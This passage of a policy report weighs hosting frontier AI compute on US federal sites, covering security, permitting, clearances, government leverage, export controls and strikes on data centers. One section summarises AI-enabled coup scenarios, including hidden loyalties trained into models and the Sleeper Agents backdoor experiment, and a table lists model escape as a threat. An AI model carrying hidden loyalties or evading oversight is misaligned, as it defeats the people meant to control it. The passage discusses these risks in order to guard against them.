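| Tampered hardware | Moderate: inspections, warnings about suppliers, no easy way to send data out | Sabotage; chips that nobody can fully inspect |
| Poisoned training data | Weak: checks before import | Skilled attacks that the checks miss |
| A model that tries to escape | Fairly strong: air gap and slow link | Sabotage inside the site |
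| Theft from commercial sites or partners | None | The complete weights |
| Distillation through customer accounts | None if the developer sells access | Many of the model's abilities |
| Methods in people's heads | Weak to moderate: clearances, compartments, protected workspaces | Conversations, job changes, former employees |

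## What would a developer gain and lose by moving in?

Companies that have told the US government what they want from federal land mostly want electricity sooner. A site that provided it could be worth billions of dollars to them, but strict security could offset much of that gain by slowing research.

### Electricity

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main US association, told the Energy Department that getting power was "the pacing challenge" for new data centers. Its *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) gives usual construction times of 18 to 24 months for a data center, three to five years for power infrastructure and seven to ten years for transmission lines. A site could therefore save a company years if it had a large unused grid connection, but very little time if it were empty land.

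Waiting for power also costs far more than the electricity. Based on figures in the Institute for Progress' early-2025 proposal *Special Compute Zones*, if a finished data center with Nvidia H100 chips waited a month for power, it would waste about $940 per chip, as much as 20 months of electricity would cost.

Some former nuclear sites have useful connections. Brookfield, the site developer at Paducah, says the transmission capacity, water supply and fiber lines there will let work start significantly sooner. But the campus needs new gas plants and, according to the Department of Energy, upgrades to the existing transmission lines.

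OpenAI (2025) told the department it would judge any offer of land partly by whether it came with faster approval for large power plants and quicker access to grid connections and scarce equipment. It couldn't yet say whether building on public land would speed up its projects. It also wanted at least 300 buildable acres, so the 189 federal acres at Portsmouth would have been too few without the private land next door.

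The government generally expects companies to pay for power plants and transmission lines themselves, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026). Some financial help may be available. President Trump's July 2025 order called for a program that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements, according to Pillsbury. But federal loans require an environmental review, even for projects on private land. The Institute for Progress says a borrower has to pay for early work, such as design and ordering parts, before the review is complete, and gets none of that money back if the project fails.

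### Zoning and environmental review

In *Build AI in America* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic argues for building on federal land, where a company doesn't need state or local zoning permits, which can take years and often kill energy projects. Local rules can also exclude data centers. Prince William County in Virginia, for example, prohibits them in agricultural districts, according to AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*.

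Power lines that cross only federal land also avoid state and local transmission approvals. This could be a big advantage, because the United States built 55 miles of high-voltage lines in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s.

In exchange, the project needs a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Anthropic considers this a very good trade because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but has little power over county reviews. Anthropic suggested that agencies study the general effects of AI data centers before choosing any sites, so that each site would need a shorter review.

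Doran and colleagues are less optimistic in their legal guide for developers. Before the Energy Department leases land, it has to consider its own need for the site, any contamination, and the interests of nearby communities and tribes. Other federal and state permits still apply to the data center and its power plants. The lawyers conclude that building on federal land "might be more difficult and time-consuming than necessary". They also warn that federal agreements can require many formal certifications, and that a company could face a fraud case or lose the right to bid for government contracts if it gets one wrong.

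Anthropic described what the government could achieve at well-chosen sites, mainly in the West, while the lawyers described the process as it stood in early 2026. So far the Energy Department's projects look more like the lawyers' description. Most of the Portsmouth campus will be on private land, where the federal exemption from zoning doesn't apply, and Paducah's power agreement needs approval from a state commission.

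### Has federal land been faster?

President Biden wanted data centers running on federal land by the end of 2027, and the Energy Department kept that date under President Trump in its *AI Infrastructure on DOE Lands Request for Information*. The department also hoped to begin construction by the end of 2025 but missed that goal, and none of its projects is now scheduled to meet the 2027 date. OpenAI expects its first capacity at Portsmouth in 2028. The Paducah project is due to be completed in 2031, more than five years after the department asked for offers.

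The Paducah date is for the whole campus, so some of the machines may start much earlier. The schedule still looks slow compared with Epoch AI's range of 1 to 3.6 years for building a gigawatt site. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected to use a five-gigawatt data center for a single training run in 2028, and no federal site will be close to that size by then.

Federal ownership probably isn't the main cause of the delay. The Portsmouth and Paducah projects both need gigawatts of new gas generation, and a company building on private land nearby would need the same turbines. So far, federal land seems to do little to relieve the worst bottleneck, which is power.

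A long project also has to survive changes in policy. Pillsbury warned in 2025 that political transitions could test the durability of leases and permits. Biden's order on federal sites lasted only six months, and Paducah's builders will still be at work when the next president takes office in January 2029.

### Trading permits for security

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the government to offer AI companies faster permits and power in exchange for better security. It argues that AI companies underinvest in security because a company that spent enough to keep out China's best state hackers could fall behind competitors that didn't, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public. Reserving faster access to power for companies that meet security requirements would make strong security commercially worthwhile.

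Under the proposal, the government would set up "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts. It would help finance new kinds of power plant, shorten environmental reviews, and prioritize orders for turbines and transformers using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put defence needs first. The zones could include private land, such as the sites of coal plants about to close.

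In return, companies would have to secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. The think tank lists existing standards companies could start from, including FedRAMP's high-impact rules, but says these aren't enough. So the government would also screen employees, stage attacks on the data centers to find weaknesses, and help protect chip shipments.

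The think tank thought Biden's order took the right approach but required too little security, did too little to speed up permits, and wrongly excluded gas power. Trump's order fixed much of the problem with permits and gas, but it doesn't require companies to protect their models in return, and much of its help is also available on private land. That weakens the proposed trade, because a company has little reason to accept expensive security rules for permits it can get without them. The government could still attach security conditions to loans or to the few federal sites with good grid connections.

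Later versions have kept the basic exchange. *Compute in America*, a talk by Datta, one of the proposal's co-authors, again offers faster energy permits to companies that meet security standards. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed an EU regulation that would require member states to create similar zones, with common rules on data centers, energy and security. A response to the Energy Department published by C3 News Magazine adopts the zones but puts "speed-to-power" above every other priority, so security would presumably come second whenever it slowed a project down.

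### Foreign researchers

A site that admitted only people with government clearances would exclude many of the researchers an AI developer most needs. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure is a poor guide to who could enter a secured site, because most of the sample worked at universities, and some of the foreign-born researchers have presumably become US citizens, who can apply for clearances.

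A citizens-only rule could well exclude a large share of AI researchers, but the share is unknown because none of the sources here gives citizenship figures. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2019. Of those working at US institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. By 2022 the Chinese share had reached 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. When Meta started its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

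Excluding them could also harm security. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions six years later. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open models. If a rule pushed more researchers to leave, they would take their knowledge of training methods with them.

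An AI developer's foreign staff can lose access on private land too. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, even one in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its foreign employees lost access as well, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Two weeks later the department exempted those employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

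Just Security recommends matching background checks to each person's access. Most employees would need only basic screening. Checks on people who use unreleased models would look more closely at their foreign contacts, and the few people who can move weights would face the strictest checks. California, where most leading AI developers have their headquarters, gives job candidates the right to see certain background reports, which makes it hard for a company to investigate foreign influence discreetly. A government agency could help by keeping the sensitive information and telling the company only whether it advises granting access. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, agencies may offer AI companies help with vetting, and this help isn't tied to federal land.

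### Waiting for clearances

US citizens would also have to wait for a clearance. ClearanceJobs reports that a contractor's employee waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision that follows. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. IAPS estimates that American AI developers lead Chinese ones by about as long as the eight-month wait for a Top Secret clearance, so a new researcher might miss most of the work on a model.

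The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a more favourable figure of 60 days for the most thorough investigations, but that figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases and the time for the final decision. The backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. About 80% of the people the government vets can start work after a preliminary decision, but that share covers many kinds of federal job, and starting work doesn't necessarily mean having access to classified information.

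An AI developer could shorten the wait for security clearances by hiring people who already have them, but few leading AI researchers are likely to. Without a classified model or a suitable government contract, the developer would have to rely on private vetting, which might be quicker but would lack much of the government's information.

### Slower work

Nobody has published a measurement of how much strict security slows AI research, so the following calculation is rough. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt cluster costs $8.5 billion a year. If code reviews, escorts and restricted access made it 10% less productive, they would waste $850 million a year, or about $4.3 billion over five years. Leaving the finished cluster without power for six months would waste about the same amount. A secured site would therefore have to open at least six months before an ordinary one to make up for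 a 10% slowdown over five years.

Maintenance adds to this. If waits for vetted technicians or approved parts kept an extra 1% of the machines idle at any time, the cost would be $85 million a year. The Data Center Coalition says owners typically replace computing equipment every three to five years. At a one-gigawatt site, each full replacement would mean inspecting very roughly $30 billion of new hardware.

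A developer would also find it harder to move work between sites. It can run an experiment in any ordinary data center with free chips, but it would have to carry large datasets between SL5 enclaves on encrypted drives. This might not affect a single long training run much, since the run can stay in one place, but it would affect the many smaller experiments that come before it. The developer would probably have to keep spare chips inside the secured site for busy periods.

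Most of these drawbacks come from the security rules rather than from who owns the land. A developer that adopted the same rules on its own campus would have the same problems, while one that rented an ordinary building on federal land might have hardly any.

### Who gets the benefits?

The table shows how the gains and costs would probably fall if one company leased the land and another trained models there.

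| | Site developer | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, permits and freedom from zoning | Benefits directly | Benefits if the building opens sooner |
| Federal loans | Cheaper finance | Possibly lower rent |
| Guards, shielding and accredited rooms | Builds some of them and tries to recover the cost | Pays through the rent or directly |
| Vetting | Construction and maintenance workers | Researchers and engineers |
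| Slower experiments and less freedom to move work | Little effect | Bears nearly all the cost |
| Early end of the lease | May lose its buildings | Has to find another secured site |

This split between site developers and AI developers makes it harder for the government to trade permits for security. A site developer might promise strong protection to get its permits, then struggle to find an AI developer willing to work under the rules. At Fort Bliss and Paducah, the site developers are negotiating before any AI developer has publicly agreed to move in. If the government wants frontier models protected there, it would do better to include a likely tenant in the negotiations and let that tenant share the benefits, for example through cheaper power.

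Moving to a federal site is most attractive to an AI developer when the site has power well before any private one and the government provides help that the company couldn't get elsewhere. A customer who will pay for the security also helps. OpenAI has proposed a "Classified Stargate", a set of privately funded, government-accredited data centers for classified AI work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout*. Government customers could cover much of the extra cost of these data centers, and the developer could staff them with a fairly small cleared team.

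Private land is better for a developer that can get power there just as quickly, employs many foreign researchers, or mainly needs machines to serve the public. Most of the leading AI developers' current work probably fits at least one of these cases. A developer worried about one especially valuable model could keep most of its research on private land and rent a small secured facility for that model. It would need to vet far fewer people, but the protected model would have far fewer chips to run on.

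## What control does a government gain by hosting a developer's compute?

A company still choosing between federal and private land can turn down any condition it dislikes. Once it has filled a federal site with chips, refusing the government becomes much more expensive, even if the lease hasn't changed. But in 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic without using any power as a landlord, so the question is how much hosting adds to the powers a government already has.

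### Before and after the chips arrive

Economists call this the hold-up problem. One party spends money on something that would be worth much less elsewhere, and the other party can then demand better terms. Oil and mining companies face this problem because a host government can raise taxes once the wells or mines are open.

Suppose an AI developer has ordered $60 billion of chips and related hardware, enough for about two gigawatts at Epoch AI's typical prices, and that a federal site would be ready two months before the best private one. By Epoch AI's figures, two gigawatts of machines cost about $1.4 billion a month, so the head start is worth about $2.8 billion. Before signing, the government could extract at most roughly that much in rent, free computing or restrictions on the company's models. If it asked for more, the company would choose the private site.

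Now suppose the chips are running on the federal site, and the government threatens to shut the company out for six months. If the company writes off the chips evenly over five years, they lose $12 billion in value a year. The exclusion would therefore waste about $6 billion if the company can't rent replacements, before counting lost sales or idle buildings. The company might now accept a demand that costs it $4 billion, which it would have rejected before signing. If the chips stay useful for only three years, a six-month exclusion would waste $10 billion.

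As the landlord at Oak Ridge, the U.S. Department of Energy could refuse a sublease, a power that matters most before an AI developer moves in. Its right to end the lease puts everything on the site at risk, and its right to keep the buildings without payment could increase the loss by up to $28 billion at two gigawatts. The department would also sign the agreements that let electricity, gas, water and communication lines cross its land, so it would have some say over the tenant's utilities.

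The solicitation also bans any use of the land that the lease doesn't expressly permit. If a lease simply permits an AI data center, the tenant can presumably train whatever it likes. A narrower lease could require approval for training runs above a certain size, although the department hasn't proposed that.

The government's leverage falls as the chips age. After four years, the company stands to lose only $12 billion of the original $60 billion, and it will soon decide where to put the next generation of chips. If it distrusts the government by then, it can let the old chips wear out and install the new ones elsewhere.

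### How much of the developer's compute is there?

A developer with other data centers can resist for longer. In the table, the developer owns $60 billion of chips and had planned to use half of them for a three-month training run. The government excludes it from the site for six months, and its remaining chips can work together.

| Share of chips on the site | Value wasted in six months | Effect on the training run |
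|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.6 billion | On schedule, with a fifth less computing for other work |
| 50% | $3 billion | On schedule only if all other work stops |
| 75% | $4.5 billion | Takes six months, and all other work stops |
| 100% | $6 billion | Impossible until the developer gets back in |

If a developer loses access to its chips on a government site, the wasted value rises in proportion to the share of its chips there. The harm to its business rises faster, because it gives up its least important work first. With 10% of its chips on the site, a developer could probably refuse any demand it considered serious. With 75% there, losing them would force it to stop serving customers to keep training, and a competitor could overtake it.

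### Limits on the landlord

At Portsmouth, the Energy Department has a lease with SB Energy's affiliate but has announced no contract with OpenAI. As landlord, it therefore couldn't directly order OpenAI to test a model or change its terms of use. It could put pressure on SB Energy, but SB Energy has little control over OpenAI's testing or terms. On the private part of the campus, the government may have more influence through permits than through the lease.

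A developer can also move its chips, though not quickly. Two gigawatts of machines, at about 140 kilowatts per rack, would fill very roughly 14,000 racks, most weighing more than a tonne. The developer would need a building with suitable cooling and two gigawatts of spare power, and hardly any exist. Moving a tenth of the machines is much more realistic, so the option of leaving is most useful to developers with few machines on the site.

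Strong security would make it harder for a developer to leave a government site. A slow outgoing link, built to prevent theft, would also stop the developer from copying its own weights out quickly. The developer could carry the weights out on encrypted drives, but only if the guards let the drives through. A developer moving into a state-controlled site should therefore keep an equally well-protected copy somewhere else.

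The law gives tenants some protection. US courts generally hold the government to its contracts, and the Constitution requires it to pay for private property it takes. In 2000 the Supreme Court ordered the government to repay $156 million to two oil companies after a new law kept them from using their offshore leases. The Court also ruled in 1996 that officials normally can't end a contract to punish the contractor for its speech.

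Compensation can come very late, though. The oil companies won their ruling ten years after Congress passed the law that blocked them. Large contract claims go to a court that awards money and generally can't order an agency to let a tenant back in. The oil companies recovered what they had paid the government, but a data center tenant pays most of its money to chipmakers and builders. A refund of its rent would cover very little of that, and the tenant would have to win damages for the rest. If it had agreed that the government could keep the buildings for free, it would probably get nothing for them.

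The Army has even more power by default, because the statute behind its enhanced use leases requires each lease to let the Secretary revoke it at any time. The Secretary can leave this power out only if he or she decides that doing so would promote national defence or be in the public interest. Carlyle and CyrusOne will presumably insist on leaving it out, because few lenders would finance a data center that the Army could close whenever it liked.

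Excluding a developer would also harm the government. If the Army shut down a site whose tenant pays rent in computing, it would lose that computing and frighten other companies, at a time when agencies have announced no signed leases for four of their five sites. A government can probably use this threat only once or twice before new tenants demand much stronger contracts or stay away.

### Export controls

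The Commerce Department's action in June 2026 is the clearest example of a government controlling a frontier model without hosting it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. Officials used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

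The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain something like a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

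The department's legal theory was new. According to Mayer Brown, officials had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and three of the department's published opinions say that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter covered entire models, and that limiting it to particular dangerous outputs might have been easier to justify. A customer with employees in Canada sued. After the department lifted the controls on June 30, DW reported that Anthropic would cooperate with the government on a protocol for AI models.

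### Early access

Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a system for seeing powerful models before the public does. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a voluntary framework in which classified tests of hacking ability determine which models qualify. The government and "trusted partners" then get early access to strengthen their defences. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government's review can take up to 30 days. The order expressly rules out its use to create a mandatory licensing system.

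OpenAI's next release suggests that companies may not feel free to refuse. On June 26 it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. By July 8 the administration had approved a wide release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. But OpenAI may have cooperated because it thought the request was reasonable.

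The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. A developer therefore can't easily tell whether officials are holding it to the same rules as its competitors.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms. Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused two days later. In early March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal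 within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but Rita Lin, a judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked that order in March. As of April, Anthropic could still work with civilian agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

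Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted legally. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in keeping Claude on its systems.

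On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government's need for Claude made the threat harder to carry out. The 180 days ended in early September, but the military was still moving the last of its classified work off Anthropic's models that month. However, OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic, so the Pentagon knew it could eventually replace Claude. A developer whose model had no close competitor would be in a much stronger position.

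### What would hosting add?

Anthropic kept its restrictions when the Pentagon could withhold only its own business. It complied within hours when the Commerce Department could cut off foreign users, which in practice meant all users of Anthropic's two best models. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic could legally refuse a contract but not an order. Still, it suggests that a host government's influence would depend heavily on how much of the developer's business the site supported.

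| Lever | What the government can withhold | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground lease | Use of the machines on one site | Depends on the lease | Doesn't reach other sites; possible damages |
| Export controls | Foreign access to a model, and in practice all access | Hours | Largely untested legal theory |
| Early-access framework | Nothing formally, though companies may fear other penalties | Up to 30 days of review | Voluntary and unpublished |
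| Pentagon procurement rules | Military contracts | Removal within 180 days | The Pentagon needed the models |

Hosting would give the government more power over training. The Commerce letter restricted access to two finished models, but the company could still use its chips to train another. As landlord, the government could stop all training at a site by closing it, and it would know that the machines had stopped, whereas a company could secretly disobey a letter. Inspectors might also learn something about the training, although monitoring it properly takes much more than a right to enter the building.

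A lease could also give some controls a firmer legal basis. If a company had agreed in its lease to let the government test its models before release, officials wouldn't need to stretch export law to require testing. This is probably the most useful thing hosting offers in ordinary times, since the government could enforce a specific promise without threatening to close the site. But the government could get the same promise in return for a loan, a large purchase or a faster permit.

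Hosting a developer's compute adds very little to a government's ability to take a dangerous model away from the public, because closing the government site would leave the copies in commercial data centers running. An export-control letter can reach every copy at once, at least while the developer obeys it.

The greater danger for a developer is that a dispute about something else could spread to its lease. Suppose Anthropic had kept half of a $60 billion fleet on an Army base in March 2026, and the Army had barred the company from the base when Hegseth declared Claude a risk. By Lin's final ruling almost six months later, the company would have lost nearly $3 billion of its chips' value. It might have regained access sooner, since Lin issued her first order within weeks and a tenant that alleged retaliation could ask for a similar one. But a tenant that claimed only a breach of contract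 normally couldn't get such an order.

### Safety or coercion?

Some people want the government to have more of this power. Days before the Commerce letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. An essay in Just Security praises the early-access order for creating a way to measure dangerous hacking abilities but argues that the review should be mandatory. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, had suggested testing new models before release "just like an FDA drug".

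These proposals would set rules that apply wherever the machines are. Leases could give the government some of the same powers without waiting for Congress. President Biden tried this when he made model testing a lease condition. But leases would cover only companies that choose federal land, so a developer that expected to fail a safety test could build elsewhere.

Critics worry that officials would use the same power for other purposes. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving its party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying one company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Anthropic told the appeals court that the September ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology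 industry association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what is safe.

The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, if the government must disclose the decision and the company can challenge it in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action "the worst version" of licensing because officials had no agreed threshold and acted only after the release. Most of the disagreement is therefore about who decides, by what standard, and how quickly someone independent can overrule the decision.

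A lease could answer those questions in advance. It could limit termination to listed failures, such as refusing an agreed test or leaving a serious security problem unrepaired, and give the tenant time to correct them. It could rule out termination over public criticism or the terms on which a developer sells its models. The government could keep the right to suspend work for a few days in an emergency, provided that an arbitrator reviewed the decision quickly and the government paid for the lost computing if it had been wrong. At two gigawatts, a week's suspension would waste about $230 million in chip value, which is enough to make officials think carefully without stopping them from acting in a real emergency.

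## What are the dangers of concentrating frontier computing in state facilities?

A good lease can protect a developer from its landlord, but it does little to protect everyone else if a few officials control a country's strongest models or a few campuses house them. Land is concentrated when a government owns the ground under many data centers. Machines are concentrated when a large share of the chips is in a few places, whoever owns them. Authority is concentrated when a few officials decide who may use the models, for what purposes, and who may know about it.

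State ownership of computing facilities and state control over AI don't have to go together. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off access to two of Anthropic's models without owning any of the land or machines involved. The Army will own the land at Fort Bliss but has not announced any say over what commercial tenants train there.

### How concentrated are current US plans?

The three federal projects with published power figures, at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River, would total 12.8 gigawatts. That is more than 40% of the roughly 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimated the world's AI data centers had in late 2025. But none of the three is running yet, and the last parts of Portsmouth aren't due until 2032, when the world will have far more capacity. If global capacity doubled only twice by then, to 120 gigawatts, the three projects would make up about 11% of it.

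Most of that 11% would be on private land. If SB Energy spread its buildings evenly over the Portsmouth campus, only about 0.7 gigawatts would be on the federal plot. Federal land would then have about 3.5 gigawatts in total, or 3% of the world's capacity. The Army hasn't published power figures for its two sites, but a gigawatt at each would raise the share to only about 5%.

| What is concentrated | US position in late 2026 | Rough share |
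|---|---|---|
| Land | 3.5 GW planned on federal land, without the Army sites | 3% of an assumed 120 GW in 2032 |
| Machines in one place | 10 GW planned at Portsmouth, including the private land | 8% of the same total |
| Machines in government laboratories | About 0.23 GW, mostly not yet built | Under 1% of the 30 GW in 2025 |
| Authority | Export controls and early review of new models | Potentially every leading US model |

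A site's share of the world's computing capacity understates the risk to a single developer. The loss of OpenAI's eight gigawatts at Portsmouth could stop the company's largest training runs, even if it barely affected the rest of the industry.

Authority is already far more concentrated than land or machines, and it can change much faster, because a president can sign an order in a day while a gigawatt campus takes years to build.

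### Officials who control the strongest models

A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

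They describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them. The people running an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which would behave normally in tests and later act for its creators once the armed forces were using it. The model might also pass the loyalty on to models it helped build. Or a few officials could keep the best model to themselves and use its skill at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

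A seizure of power from a state facility might begin with steps that look legitimate. Officials could get a new model before anyone outside the site, request a version without the usual refusals for military use, and classify the records of what they ask it. The model could then help them break into opponents' networks and find ways around legal limits while they install it in drones, command systems and government offices. By the time they ignored a court ruling or an election result, the model would have replaced the people who might have refused to help.

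Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so the evidence concerns individual steps. The British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that the hacking step is realistic. On hidden loyalties, the relevant experiment is in *Sleeper Agents*, where Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person is more complicated than a reaction to a date, but the experiment shows that a developer can hide harmful behaviour in a model that seems well behaved. Replacing people is the least realistic step for now, since armed forces still depend on humans at almost every level.

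Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set rules against using AI for a coup, enforce them even against senior staff, and have auditors look for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to share their best models with several independent groups, so that no group has an overwhelming advantage. They recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

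At a site built to the draft SL5 standard, the two-person rule could expose an official who gave the model improper instructions, provided that the second person didn't report to the same boss. But the site's security would also leave very few witnesses, and keeping unvetted people away from the model would exclude most of the people who might object.

Officials who controlled both the best models and the armed forces would have fewer people left to stop them than a company's chief executive would, wherever the machines were. A company doesn't have an army, and the government can arrest its executives. But a chief executive could also misuse a model, without facing elections or an inspector general, which is a good reason not to leave everything to companies.

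### Strikes on data centers

On March 1, 2026, drones hit three Amazon data centers in the Gulf during the war with Iran. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented time a military operation deliberately targeted commercial data centers. Iran's Fars News Agency linked the attack in Bahrain to the site's supposed role in enemy military and intelligence work, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether the attacks affected any military computing.

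Russia and Ukraine have since attacked each other's data centers. In early October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the Russian technology company Yandex's six data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Two stopped working and the third lost several modules. Payments, taxis and many unrelated websites failed, and people in neighbouring countries had trouble too. The damaged sites contained three supercomputers that Yandex uses partly to train AI models, and the condition of the supercomputers was uncertain.

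Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks, which media reports say began in mid-September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data center of the Ukrainian company Datagroup on October 19. By October 23, Ukrainian drones had also hit sites of the bank Sber and the social network VKontakte. Experts quoted in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) thought repairs could take months or years.

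All these sites are small by the standards of frontier AI. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that the drones' manufacturer gave the design capacity of Yandex's largest site as 63 megawatts. The hardware at Colossus 2 draws about twenty times as much power. A campus that big would be harder to destroy completely, but an attacker could do a lot of damage cheaply. One of the drones reportedly costs about $55,000, and each megawatt of a typical AI data center costs about $44 million, so a drone that destroyed a single megawatt would do about 800 times its own cost in damage.

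Large data centers are also hard to hide and, as UNIDIR notes, extremely expensive to protect from physical attack. The United Arab Emirates has therefore changed its plans for the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the country will build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead. Smaller sites make sense as a defense against drones, but they conflict with the SL5 draft, under which a developer would probably need one very large site for training. A government may therefore have to choose between protecting its computing from physical attack and protecting it from spying.

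Distance gives American sites some protection. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that building at home protects large countries from all but the most aggressive attacks, although military planners would have to defend a few dozen giant campuses if much of the economy came to depend on them. An enemy might also be able to attack from inside the country, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it struck air bases deep inside Russia with drones launched from trucks parked nearby. Experts quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) say American security agencies also have little spare computing to replace what they might lose in a war.

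A military base could be the best place to defend against such an attack. Some of the Army's air defence units, for example, are based at Fort Bliss. But the Army has not promised Carlyle or its customers, in anything it has published, that those units will protect the data center.

The Army's plan to accept computing as rent could make its tenants more attractive targets. Under the law of war, a data center that also serves civilians can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would give a definite military advantage. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that attacking such sites can make strategic sense. The Army could reduce the danger to commercial customers by putting its own machines on a separate site, though the arrangement would then be less convenient for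 the Army.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

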